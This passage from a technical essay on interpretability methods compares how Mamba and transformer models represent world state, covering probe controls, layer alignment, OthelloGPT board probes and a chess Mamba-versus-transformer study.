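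Researchers can avoid this by probing the stream, which can have the same width in both models, but those probes don't directly test storage. Jiang's study of small formal tasks, the main matched comparison, probes only the stream. In its small Mamba-2 models, the stream has 128 numbers, while each layer's unprobed recurrent state has 512 × 24 = 12,288.

The residual stream is easy to extract incorrectly because software exposes it differently for each architecture. Jiang uses the vector immediately after a block, before any final normalisation. Code that saves Mamba's stream without adding the block's output gets the vector from one block earlier. The resulting error was 0.31 times the size of the correct vector in the middle of the network and over 0.90 times at either end.

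Pythia, a family of pretrained transformers, has a different problem. The last entry in its list of hidden states comes after the final normalisation, a rescaling step before the output, while the other entries come before it. The software raises no error in either case. These mismatches distort probe results most at the ends of the network, including the late layers where researchers may claim that a state becomes readable.

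Jiang describes a false result caused by probing one tensor and deleting the probe's direction from another. Because of this mismatch, an earlier analysis suggested that pretrained Mamba had no layer where the deletion did much harm. When both steps used the same tensor, the deletion did considerable harm in at least one layer.

### Lining up the layers

The lists of hidden states can also be misaligned. In the HuggingFace library, the Mamba code records a vector after each block, while the Pythia code records one before each block, so entries with the same number come from different depths. Jiang checked the alignment by finding the embedding, the vector that enters the first block. The embedding contains nothing about earlier tokens, so a probe trained on it to identify which of two types the most recent unclosed bracket is should score about 0.5. The probe scored 0.4962.

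Matching block numbers still isn't enough when networks differ in depth. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, although they are broadly similar in size. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) notes that two Mamba layers typically have about as many parameters as one transformer block, which contains both attention and a feed-forward network. Jiang therefore compares layers by fractional depth, which is the layer's number divided by the last layer's number, counting from zero. Layer 7 of Pythia-160M is at 7/11, or 0.64, and its nearest counterpart in Mamba-130M is layer 15, at 15/23, or 0.65.

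Fractional depth can mislead if a computation needs a fixed number of layers. Six layers are half of a 12-layer network but only a quarter of a 24-layer one, so the same six-layer computation would appear to finish earlier in the deeper model. It seems best to report layer numbers as well.

The choice of layer can also change how different two architectures look. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers by checking how often two models gave an input the same nearest neighbour. This measures similarity between models, not probe accuracy. At the final layer, pairs that included Mamba agreed on 23% of inputs in one test set, compared with 39% for pairs of transformers. The gap was smallest in the middle layers. Three of the transformers reorganised their representations in a shared direction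 at the last layer, but Mamba did not. Comparing only the final layers would exaggerate how much Mamba differs from the transformers elsewhere in the network.

Reducing a profile to its "best layer" creates another problem when several layers tie. In Jiang's four-layer models, the probe for bracket depth (how many brackets are open) scored 100% at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture. Picking the highest-scoring layer gave layer 2 in two Mamba training runs and layer 3 in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction had an effect at layer 2 but none at layer 3, so the tie-break alone made the runs appear to disagree. Jiang therefore names the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

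### Controls on the probe

Neighbouring positions in a game have nearly the same board. If researchers split individual positions at random, a probe may be trained on the board after move 30 and tested on the board after move 31 of the same game. It can then score well by recognising the game. This leak might also favour Mamba, because a Mamba layer whose gates stay near zero barely changes its memory between tokens, which would make neighbouring positions especially easy to match. Splitting by whole sequence prevents the problem. Jiang assigns 80% of sequences to training and 20% to testing before separating them into positions.

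Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much a probe can get from the data and the architecture alone. For example, probes on Karvonen's untrained chess transformers reached 75% accuracy. Each architecture needs its own baseline, because untrained networks combine earlier tokens differently depending on their architecture. An untrained transformer tends to spread its attention fairly evenly over the context, while an untrained Mamba layer gives older tokens less weight.

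This could matter for Jiang's bracket results, because bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and an equal-weight average over the context already partly captures that count. In the one run that Jiang tracked through training, the transformer's depth probes were nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, after 195 steps. Jiang doesn't include an untrained baseline, so it is hard to know how much of this early accuracy came from training.

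Probes can also learn things that the network never computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on these random labels. One layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, gave about the same accuracy on parts of speech as a random baseline but much higher selectivity.

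Selectivity is harder to compare across different networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a random network and found that accuracy dropped substantially, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. A network that keeps each word easy to identify could look less selective than one that makes words harder to tell apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike real language because it gives each word a single label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise words.

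World-state labels allow a more suitable control. Jiang shuffles whole label histories between sequences, so each sequence gets a plausible series of states from another. The only useful information left to the probe is position. Control accuracy was about 0.50 for parity, 0.18 for permutations of three objects and 0.24 for bracket depth, with no pattern across layers. The bracket figure is well above the 1/11 expected from random guessing among 11 depths, because the first few tokens can't be deeply nested and the sequences have to close their brackets by the end.

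*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control that shuffles labels separately at each position, preserving the exact mix of labels there. The study applied it to two transformers to check that its probes weren't just inferring a success rate from position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the control. The same check would suit Othello and chess, where a probe could infer much about how full the board is from the move number alone.

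A linear probe could underrate an architecture that encodes the state nonlinearly. Jiang also tried a small two-layer network as the probe. Compared with the linear probe, it improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points at the main layers, but by about 6 points at Mamba's first layer on the bracket task. Mamba may therefore encode some of the state earlier than the linear probe suggests, in a form that a linear probe can't fully decode.

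### Adjusting for chance

Probe accuracies for different tasks need a common scale, because guessing is easier with fewer classes. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is accuracy by chance, chance-normalised accuracy is

$$\tilde a = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

A normalized score of 0 means chance accuracy, and 1 means perfect accuracy. With two equally likely classes, an accuracy of 0.55 becomes $(0.55 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.10$, which is barely better than chance. With 11 equally likely classes, the same accuracy becomes $(0.55 - 0.091)/0.909$, or about 0.51, which is halfway from chance to perfect.

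The formula's usefulness depends on the value of $c$. Jiang uses 1/11 for bracket depth, although position alone gives 0.2423. A probe that used only position would therefore get a normalised score of $(0.2423 - 0.0909)/0.9091$, or about 0.17.

The effect is larger in chess. If a probe labels 90% of squares correctly, setting $c$ to 1/13, for 13 equally likely classes, gives a corrected score of 0.89. Setting $c$ to the 75% from Karvonen's untrained networks gives $(0.90 - 0.75)/0.25 = 0.60$. The second score better reflects what training added, but it corrects for more than guessing.

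### Matching task accuracy

Probe results can also differ because one model has learned its task better. Jiang ran into this with 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba trained on bracket sequences. A probe for the type of the most recent unclosed bracket scored near chance (0.5) in one Pythia run and 0.808 in one Mamba run. The runs also differed in task accuracy, so this large gap may not be due to architecture alone.

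Jiang then probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy, and again at the end of training.

| Model | Task accuracy at the two checkpoints | Probe accuracy at the two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.986, 0.989 | 0.844, 0.856 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.849, 0.871 |

The apparent architecture effect disappeared. At the first checkpoint, the models' probe accuracies differed by about half a percentage point, less than either model changed between its own two checkpoints. The four checkpoints show that the original gap of roughly 30 points came from how far training had progressed, but they can't rule out a small difference between architectures. The match in task accuracy is also approximate, since Mamba was slightly ahead.

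Models can't always be matched on accuracy. In separate small tasks that involved counting in cycles, Jiang's transformers didn't reach accuracy comparable to Mamba's within the shared training budget. Jiang reported the accuracy-matched results for Mamba alone, so the difference between architectures on those tasks is unresolved.

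## Othello: board state layer by layer

Othello provides the most detailed evidence of the depth at which a board becomes readable, and nearly all of it comes from transformers. Much of it comes from a single network, OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights, which Li and colleagues trained on random legal games. Several later papers reuse those weights, so agreement among their results partly reflects one training run.

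The network's top choice was illegal about 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. It doesn't seem to have memorised its training games, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of about 5%. All the probe results below come from networks trained on random games.

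### Two sets of labels

Li and colleagues first labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at every depth, while probes with one hidden layer did well, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues then showed that the same network represented the board linearly, in terms of whether each piece belonged to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in an eight-layer network they trained themselves.

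The table gives probe accuracy in percent on held-out games. The first three columns of results come from Nanda and colleagues' paper, which includes Li and colleagues' black/white probes for comparison.

| Layer | Black/white, linear | Black/white, nonlinear | Mine/yours, linear | Hazineh: black/white, linear | Hazineh: mine/yours, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
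| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The two mine/yours columns agree to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer, so they were almost certainly measured at the same depths. The black/white columns do not match as closely. In the first row, Hazineh and colleagues' linear probe scored 75.7% after the first layer, but the corresponding figure from the other network is 62.2%. The other network's older figures probably start with the vector that enters the first layer. If so, each belongs one layer earlier than the table shows, and the nonlinear probe would then have reached 88.6% after one layer, close to the 90.9% for linear mine/yours probes.

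Nanda and colleagues also report that guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%. Taking that as chance, the mine/yours probes have a chance-normalised accuracy of about 0.76 after the first layer and 0.99 after the seventh, while the black/white linear probes never exceed 0.35. Linear probes on an untrained copy of the network scored only 34–37%, so guessing is the more demanding baseline.

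Per-square accuracy can make an early layer look better than it is. A probe with 90.9% accuracy gets about six of the 64 squares wrong on an average board, while one with 99.6% accuracy makes about one mistake every four boards.

### Why the relative labels are linear

A legal Othello move traps at least one of the opponent's discs, whatever their colour. The network has to predict Black's moves at some tokens and White's at others. If it represents discs as mine or yours, it can use the same rules for both players.

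This also explains why linear probes failed on the original labels. For one occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $s$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black exactly when $ms = 1$:

| Disc belongs to | Next to move | $m$ | $s$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side to move | Black | 1 | 1 | black |
| side to move | White | 1 | −1 | white |
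| opponent | Black | −1 | 1 | white |
| opponent | White | −1 | −1 | black |

Suppose the residual stream holds $m$ and $s$ in separate directions. A linear probe for "black" computes a score $am + bs + c$, which should be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the other two. The scores of the first and last rows sum to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive, but the two middle scores also sum to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $s$ nonlinearly, which is why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

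The black/white linear probes scored about 75%, close to what a probe would score by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. After $t$ moves there are $4 + t$ discs on the board, so about 47% of squares are empty on average over the first 59 moves, and such a probe would be right about 73% of the time. The black/white probes apparently recovered where the discs were but very little about their colours.

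In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass. The transcripts that Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) use in *From States to Dynamics* don't mark passes, so the same colour sometimes moves twice in a row. They replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues instead assign "mine" by whether the step number is odd or even. Labels based on odd and even steps would be reversed after an unmarked pass, and probe accuracy would fall even if the network represented the board correctly.

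### Assembling the board in parallel

Empty squares are easy to track because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves into the current token's vector. The direction these heads write for "played" is nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty" (average cosine similarity −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). A probe that only separated empty from occupied squares scored 76.8% just before these heads and 98.9% just after.

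This accounts for much of the first layer's 90.9%. If the probe got every empty square right, it labelled about 83% of discs correctly. The network still has to compute many of the captures.

Some attention heads attend to only one player's moves. In the eight-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, practically all the attention patterns in the third and fourth layers followed either the side to move or its opponent, but only about a quarter did in the last two layers. Early heads also attended to moves from the whole game, while later ones attended mostly to recent moves. A head that attends to one player's moves could provide an initial estimate in which each disc still belongs to whoever placed it, and the network could then correct this for captures.

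The latest move often determines a square's colour regardless of the square's history. Suppose White has just played E6 and also has a disc on C4, and there is a disc on D5, which lies between them on a diagonal. The disc on D5 must now be white, because White would have just captured it if it had been black. The network can therefore label D5 from the latest move, the disc on C4 and the fact that D5 is occupied, without working out how often D5 changed colour before.

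This rule requires the colour of C4, which could depend on earlier captures. Having several layers helps because the rules in one layer can all run at once and add their results to the residual stream, and rules in the next layer can use the improved board. The number of layers then limits the length of a chain of dependent corrections, which is much less restrictive than needing one layer per move.

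*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, gives evidence that OthelloGPT uses many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules, from a neuron in the second layer. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", which is the colour of whoever just played A4, as seen by the player about to move.

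The rule doesn't check the colours of B4, C4 or D4, so it could go wrong when A4 is legal because of captures along another line. Lin and colleagues also report that the network often strengthens and weakens its board representation during a single pass, as one would expect if later neurons correct the mistakes of rough early rules.

Their best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objects that the individual parts of any fast parallel computation look like this. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of many simple operations, and a processor running a short program to check legal moves performs a long series of local checks. The objection seems right, and it makes "bag of heuristics" a weak basis for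 claims about what the network understands. It matters less for the layer profile, because on either account the network can compute many parts of the board at the same time.

To find rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activation from the board, the latest move and the discs just captured. The trees had a maximum depth of four. In the sixth layer, they explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

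They also switched off only the neurons that matched one pattern of discs. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the probability of a move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference supports the rules the trees found, but in most positions the move kept much more than 1% of its original probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

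However, the neurons that are easiest to describe with rules are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network mainly works out legal moves from the board. Singh and colleagues describe the first five layers as building a more distributed board representation, so their count of 913 neurons is better evidence about how the network uses a board representation than about how it builds one. They also cite a 2025 study by Maar that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from one token to later ones. An account based only on rules about the current board would not cover these circuits.

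Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which discs the latest move had flipped. The probes' score rose from 74.8 after the first layer to 97.1 after the sixth, where 100 means no false alarms or missed captures. A step-by-step procedure would need these captures to turn the previous board into the current one. The network has too few layers for that procedure, but it could store the captures at each token and read several of them at once at later tokens.

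### When the board is ready

Cao and colleagues' linear probe was about equally accurate after each of the last three layers. On 1,000 held-out games, it scored 99.40% after the sixth layer, 99.48% after the seventh and 99.43% after the eighth. These scores are within about 0.1 percentage points of the older results and are consistent with the division of labour that Singh and colleagues describe.

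They also tried a tensor product probe, which has to treat all the squares in a similar way. An ordinary linear probe learns separate weights for each square. The tensor product probe describes each square with one short vector and each kind of content with another, then combines them through weights that all the squares share. It has only 58% as many weights but scored 99.20% after the sixth layer, compared with 99.37% for the ordinary probe in the same test. The network's directions for "mine" on different squares therefore share a good deal of structure, even if it learned separate rules for different parts of the board.

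A probe could reach high average accuracy by mostly predicting typical boards. Cao and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 pairs of games that were identical until the last move. In one game, the last move captured exactly one disc. In the other, the same player made a different legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc, measured before softmax, differed by about 14 between the two games. A difference that large can shift nearly all the predicted probability from one colour to the other. The researchers had fitted the probe on most of these games, so the result is better evidence that the activations respond to individual captures than that the probe generalises.

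The legal moves can sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's output step would have ranked all the legal moves at the top. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so a cruder method than working out the full board may be good enough. An average over a whole game can therefore combine two different ways of choosing a move.

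Hazineh and colleagues trained networks of one to eight layers on more than 20 million random games. A one-layer network with one attention head predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the best of the larger networks reached 99.9%. Probe accuracy after the first layer was about the same in the one-, four- and eight-layer networks, so a probe can decode much of the board after one layer even when the network has no later layers to use it. However, editing the one-layer network's activations along the probe's directions had little effect on its choice of move.

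A recurrent model with a probe accuracy of 90% on Othello would only match a transformer after one layer, and the probe would still get several squares wrong on a typical board. To match the transformer's later layers, the recurrent model would need a probe accuracy well above 99%.

### Blocking the training signal from later moves

A transformer can attend to earlier tokens when it computes the current board. Rofin and colleagues used myopic training, a method from Wu and colleagues, to investigate how much of that computation is done in advance at those earlier tokens.

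In ordinary training, a bad prediction at move 40 can change what the network computes at move 10, because move 40 reads from move 10 through attention. Myopic training blocks that signal. The network can still read what it computed at earlier tokens, but training does not reinforce a computation at move 10 merely because it will be useful at move 40. Positions still share weights.

Rofin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on random Othello games, one of them myopic, each with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Linear probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network than from the other. The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and true square values instead of the share of squares predicted correctly, so their scores can't be compared with the 99% figures for OthelloGPT.

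This result is a little surprising, because every token in an Othello game is a query position, so representing the board would have helped the myopic network throughout the game. The likely explanation involves the squares that Rofin and colleagues call useless, whose colours don't affect the next move but may decide a capture much later. Because myopic training doesn't reward recording those colours early, the network would have to reconstruct them from the move history once they became relevant, using a limited number of layers.

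The myopic network's weaker board representation may be a general result of poor training, since its training was less stable and it never reached the same task performance. The experiment also had only one run of each kind. Two other experiments in the same paper make this explanation less convincing but don't rule it out.

In the first task, a two-layer transformer read ten random symbols and then had to name the symbol that most often followed "A". The natural solution is to record at each token whether the previous symbol was an "A", even though this doesn't help predict the next random symbol. Over ten runs, ordinary transformers averaged 99% accuracy on the first answer and myopic ones averaged 76%. On a simpler task, naming the most common symbol, myopic training did no harm. Myopic training therefore seems to hurt most when the model has to compute something at earlier tokens that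 only later tokens need.

The second experiment used small models trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised their prediction loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and other simple syntax did about as well as before. So a network can get considerably worse at its task without all its probe scores falling. This result is only partly reassuring, because simple syntax is much more local than an Othello board.

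An Othello transformer probably prepares some of its board state for later use. A transformer can carry state forward as partial results in its stored keys and values, and it can return to the raw moves if those results are inadequate. This weakens the idea that recurrent models carry state forward while transformers recompute everything from the moves.

A similar experiment on Mamba would block the training signal where the recurrent state passes from one token to the next. This would probably do more harm, because training would not reward Mamba for keeping information that only later tokens need, and Mamba can't look back at the original moves. If the board were still readable, that would suggest that the board representation arises largely as a by-product of predicting the next move.

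### Mamba on Othello

At least one public project, othello_mamba, has trained Mamba on Othello. The developer alxndrTL published it as a complete training example for a Mamba library. According to the developer's description on Ecosyste.ms' *mamba.py* page, the code can train Mamba or Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, and a user can easily substitute a transformer. The project could therefore support a matched comparison.

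The published claims about the Mamba model's results are brief. According to the show notes for an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, it had higher board accuracy than OthelloGPT and needed less data, but it became less accurate as the game went on and took longer to train than a transformer of the same size. The notes give no figures for legal moves or probe accuracy and don't identify the layers behind the board-accuracy claim, so they aren't enough to conclude that Mamba represents the board better.

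Mamba's decline over the game may reflect the task getting harder, since longer games involve more captures, rather than forgetting. Cao and colleagues found that OthelloGPT also gave more probability to illegal moves later in the game, even though it can attend to every earlier move.

A limited search found no layer-by-layer comparison of Mamba with a matched transformer on Othello. The search did not cover LSTMs or newer recurrent designs such as RWKV and xLSTM, so a comparison involving one of those may exist.

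The choice of labels would be especially important in such a study. If a recurrent state stored discs as mine or yours, the value of every uncaptured disc would have to change sign after each ordinary turn. Mamba's memory factors lie between 0 and 1, so they can't reverse a stored value. Mamba could more easily store discs as black or white, a labeling that changes only when a disc is captured. The matrix $C_t$, which controls what leaves the recurrent state, could then reverse the sign on White's turns and write mine and yours to the residual stream. This is only a guess about what training would find, but if it is right, black and white may be the best labels for probing the recurrent state and the worst for probing the residual stream.

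Mamba would also need to track whose turn it is. GPT-style transformers usually receive each token's position as input, which makes it easy to learn to tell odd turns from even ones. Mamba normally doesn't, so it would have to count moves or infer the turn some other way. Its mine/yours accuracy might therefore rise at a later layer than the transformer's, even if it computed captures just as early. A separate probe for the side to move would reveal this.

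The two models would need to train on the same games in the same order, with residual streams of the same width. Cao and colleagues found that in one widely used file of Othello games, E6 is the first move in only 10.8% of games, although by symmetry it should be 25%. This imbalance wouldn't matter much if both models used that file, but it could distort a comparison between models trained on different files.

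The comparison should match the models on both top-choice accuracy and how much probability they give to illegal moves, preferably at several points in the game. Two models with the same top-choice accuracy could differ considerably on the second measure. OthelloGPT's top choice is almost never illegal, but when Cao and colleagues had it generate complete games by sampling from its probabilities, 115 of 1,000 contained an illegal move.

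The probes should then read the residual stream after every layer and, for Mamba, the recurrent state as well, with both sets of labels. Scores for empty and occupied squares should be separate, because a model can find the empty squares from a list of moves without tracking any captures. The most informative squares would be those whose discs have changed colour several times and don't affect the next move. If Mamba maintains a running board, those discs should be readable from its recurrent state throughout the game. If it mainly stores moves and reconstructs the relevant squares, linear probes on the recurrent state should do badly on those discs, while probes on the residual stream should do best on squares that affect the next move.

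## Chess: Mamba and a transformer trained on the same games

Chess, unlike Othello, has a published pair of models that one person trained on the same games. In 2024, Hailey Collet (HaileyStorm on Hugging Face) trained a Mamba model and a transformer, each with about 50 million parameters, and described them in *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*. Collet probed only the Mamba model and did not try to decode individual squares. The project therefore compares how well the two architectures play, but not how well board state can be decoded from them.

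### Two models, one schedule

Both models learned to predict the next character in games from Lichess. The two main datasets had 19.1 million and 46.8 million games, and Collet added about 9 million games between stronger players for the later phases of training. White won every game. Training ran to 97.4 million games, so some must have been repeated. The models used the same 28-character vocabulary and learning-rate schedule, and Collet counted padding separately to ensure that both were trained on the same amount of chess.

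The final Mamba model has 29 layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a state size of 32 per channel. Collet suggests starting with twice as many layers as a transformer would have, then removing a few to make room for a larger state. The 29 layers fit this suggestion, as they are three fewer than twice the 16 in Karvonen's 50-million-parameter chess transformer.

This was the third Mamba configuration of that size, after one with 48 narrow layers and one with 19 wide ones. The first seemed to play so badly that Collet ran a series of smaller experiments on depth, width and state size. Part of the problem was a bug in the evaluation script, which mishandled the letter "c", as in the move Nc3. After Collet fixed the bug and repeated the evaluations, the third configuration was clearly the best. In the small experiments, a larger state helped a little, but a wider and deeper model with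 16 numbers of state per channel beat a smaller one with 32.

Collet reports no similar search for the transformer, which may have given Mamba an advantage. On the other hand, the shared training settings started from those of Karvonen's transformer. Collet later concluded that the learning rate had dropped too early, which could have hurt one architecture more than the other. The comparison also includes only one final model of each kind.

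### Win rates, and what random openings test

The main opponent was a version of lc0, a neural-network chess engine, that was slightly weaker than the Stockfish engine at its lowest level.

| | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against lc0 | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| Win rate after 20 random opening moves | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| Share of the original win rate kept | 61% | 60% |

Collet's final tests against Stockfish used 1,000 games. If the lc0 figures also come from 1,000 games each, the gap of 3.7 percentage points is a little under two standard errors, and the gap of 3.2 points is about one and a half. Mamba also had the higher win rate throughout training and made fewer illegal moves against Stockfish, so this Mamba model probably has a small real advantage over this transformer.

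Collet takes the similar decline after random openings as a sign that Mamba's internal state is stable. However, a model can play worse after random moves while still representing the board accurately. In a similar test against Stockfish, the win rate of Karvonen's 16-layer transformer fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. It rose to 43.2% when Karvonen added a "skill vector", computed from the average difference between games by strong and weak players, to the model's activations. A probe for player skill also classified 99.4% of the randomly opened games as low-skill. The transformer had apparently started to imitate weak players, since it could hardly have recovered so much strength this way if it no longer represented where the pieces were.

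The same could have happened in Collet's models. Collet attributes their smaller decline to better training data, but the opponent was also different. The share of legal moves after a random opening would measure board tracking more directly than the win rate does.

### Three summaries of a position

Collet's linear probes had three targets:

- the position's value after Mamba's latest move, as estimated by lc0
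- the change in that value from before the move to after it
- the net material balance, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop worth 3, and so on

Collet trained the probes on 14,000 games and tested them on 5,000, with separate results for each layer and move number. Collet presents the results as heatmaps and gives no accuracy figures in the text, but describes accuracy as high overall for material balance and slightly higher for change in value than for value itself. Some heatmaps show accuracy raised to the second or fifth power to make differences easier to see. The fifth power turns 95% into 77% and 90% into 59%, so a strong contrast in colour can reflect a small difference in accuracy.

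None of the three targets describes a board. Take this opening:

`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6`

The board changes eight times, but the material balance changes only twice. It goes to +3 for White when the bishop takes a knight, then back to 0 when a pawn takes the bishop. The notation marks both captures with an "x". A model could roughly track captures without representing where the remaining pieces stand. Collet acknowledges that material balance is only a rough proxy for the state of the game and leaves probes for individual pieces to future work.

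The three probes are also not fully independent evidence, because value and change in value were strongly correlated in Collet's check on 1,500 games, especially after move 15. Value and material balance were barely correlated, which Collet says was expected. This is odd, because a player who is a queen ahead is usually winning. The engine's estimates may have been noisy, or one of the targets may have contained an error. Either problem would make the value probes hard to interpret.

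### The missing baseline

Collet gives no baseline for any of the probes. A baseline is especially necessary because White won every training game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe classifies White as ahead, level or behind, and that White is ahead at move 30 in 80% of the games. A probe that always predicted "ahead", regardless of the activations, would be 80% accurate. Its chance-normalised accuracy with $c = 1/3$ would be $(0.80 - 0.33)/0.67 = 0.70$.

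The probed games may differ from the training games. According to the repository page, *chess mamba vs xformer*, the probe scripts are modified versions of the scripts that play the models against engines. The probed games were therefore probably ones Mamba played itself, and it wins about three quarters of its games against lc0. This would make "White is ahead" a less reliable guess than in the training data, but still a good one late in the game. Near the start, before any captures, "level" would almost always be correct, so each move number needs a separate baseline.

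An untrained network would be a useful second baseline. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, for linear probes on an untrained chess transformer. The probes scored 0.85 for whether the player to move still has a queen and 0.82 for whether that player still has both bishops, but only 0.26 for the pieces on individual squares and 0.00 for whether the player is in check. The first two properties are common and depend heavily on how long the game has lasted, so a probe can predict them well even from an untrained network. Material balance is more like these two properties than like a full board.

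### Can one Mamba layer do the work?

Collet found that probes at layer zero were accurate for part of the game. Probe accuracy was also low at a few scattered layers, with no gradual change in the layers on either side. Collet concludes from these patterns that Mamba can build and use the three quantities within a single layer.

The accuracy at layer zero has a simpler explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, on the first layer of a chess transformer. The features reconstructed the board with an F1 of only 0.01 when they ignored pieces still on their starting squares, but 0.52 when they counted those pieces, because how far into the transcript a move comes is enough to guess much of an early board. If Collet's first-layer probes did best when the answer was easiest to guess, the same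 explanation would apply, and Mamba need not have computed anything about the position.

The scattered weak layers don't support the claim either. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, a quantity readable after one block should usually still be readable after the next. It would be strange for blocks to repeatedly erase the material balance and then restore it. Some probes may have trained badly, or the probes may have read each block's output without the stream. In the second case, a low score would mean only that the block added little information about material. A high score wouldn't show that the block computed the material balance alone, since its input already contains the results of earlier blocks.

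A weaker version of the claim is plausible. On the supervised task in Walker and Lyons, recurrent models with just two layers were almost perfectly accurate on human games, so recurrent models can work out a chess position in very few layers when training requires it. But Walker and Lyons's main models used newer designs with more flexible memory updates, and nothing in the training of Collet's Mamba rewarded computing the position early. To test the claim directly, Collet would have to probe the input and output of each block and show that a single block makes the quantity readable, and more so than in an untrained network.

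### Square-by-square probes of a transformer

Karvonen's work is the obvious model for the missing half of Collet's comparison. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) reported the first results in January, with linear probes classifying 99.2% of squares correctly. Karvonen's later paper reports results for two transformers with 512-dimensional residual streams, trained on 16 million Lichess games. The probes used mine/yours labels and were tested on 10,000 games that neither they nor the models had trained on.

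| Transformer | Legal moves (task accuracy) | Best probe accuracy, trained | Best probe accuracy, untrained | Chance-normalised, untrained as chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% | 0.96 |
| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The 8-layer probe makes an average of 0.58 errors per board, while the 16-layer probe makes 0.26.

When Karvonen and colleagues excluded empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, F1 for linear probes fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so most of the probes' accuracy doesn't come from pieces that have never moved. Collet's material probes would need a similar check on positions where the balance isn't easy to guess.

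Probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer transformer, but the 16-layer one doesn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. Both are three quarters of the way through the network. The deeper network spread the computation over twice as many layers and ended up with a more accurate board, whereas Karvonen had expected a transformer to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. A late peak, including one in a 29-layer Mamba, therefore wouldn't show that the architecture needs that many layers.

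Finishing the comparison would take fairly little work because the hard part, training two models on the same data, is already done. The repository includes the final checkpoints of both 50-million-parameter models, so a researcher could run Karvonen's probes on each, with an untrained copy of each as a baseline.

### Where the recurrent model loses

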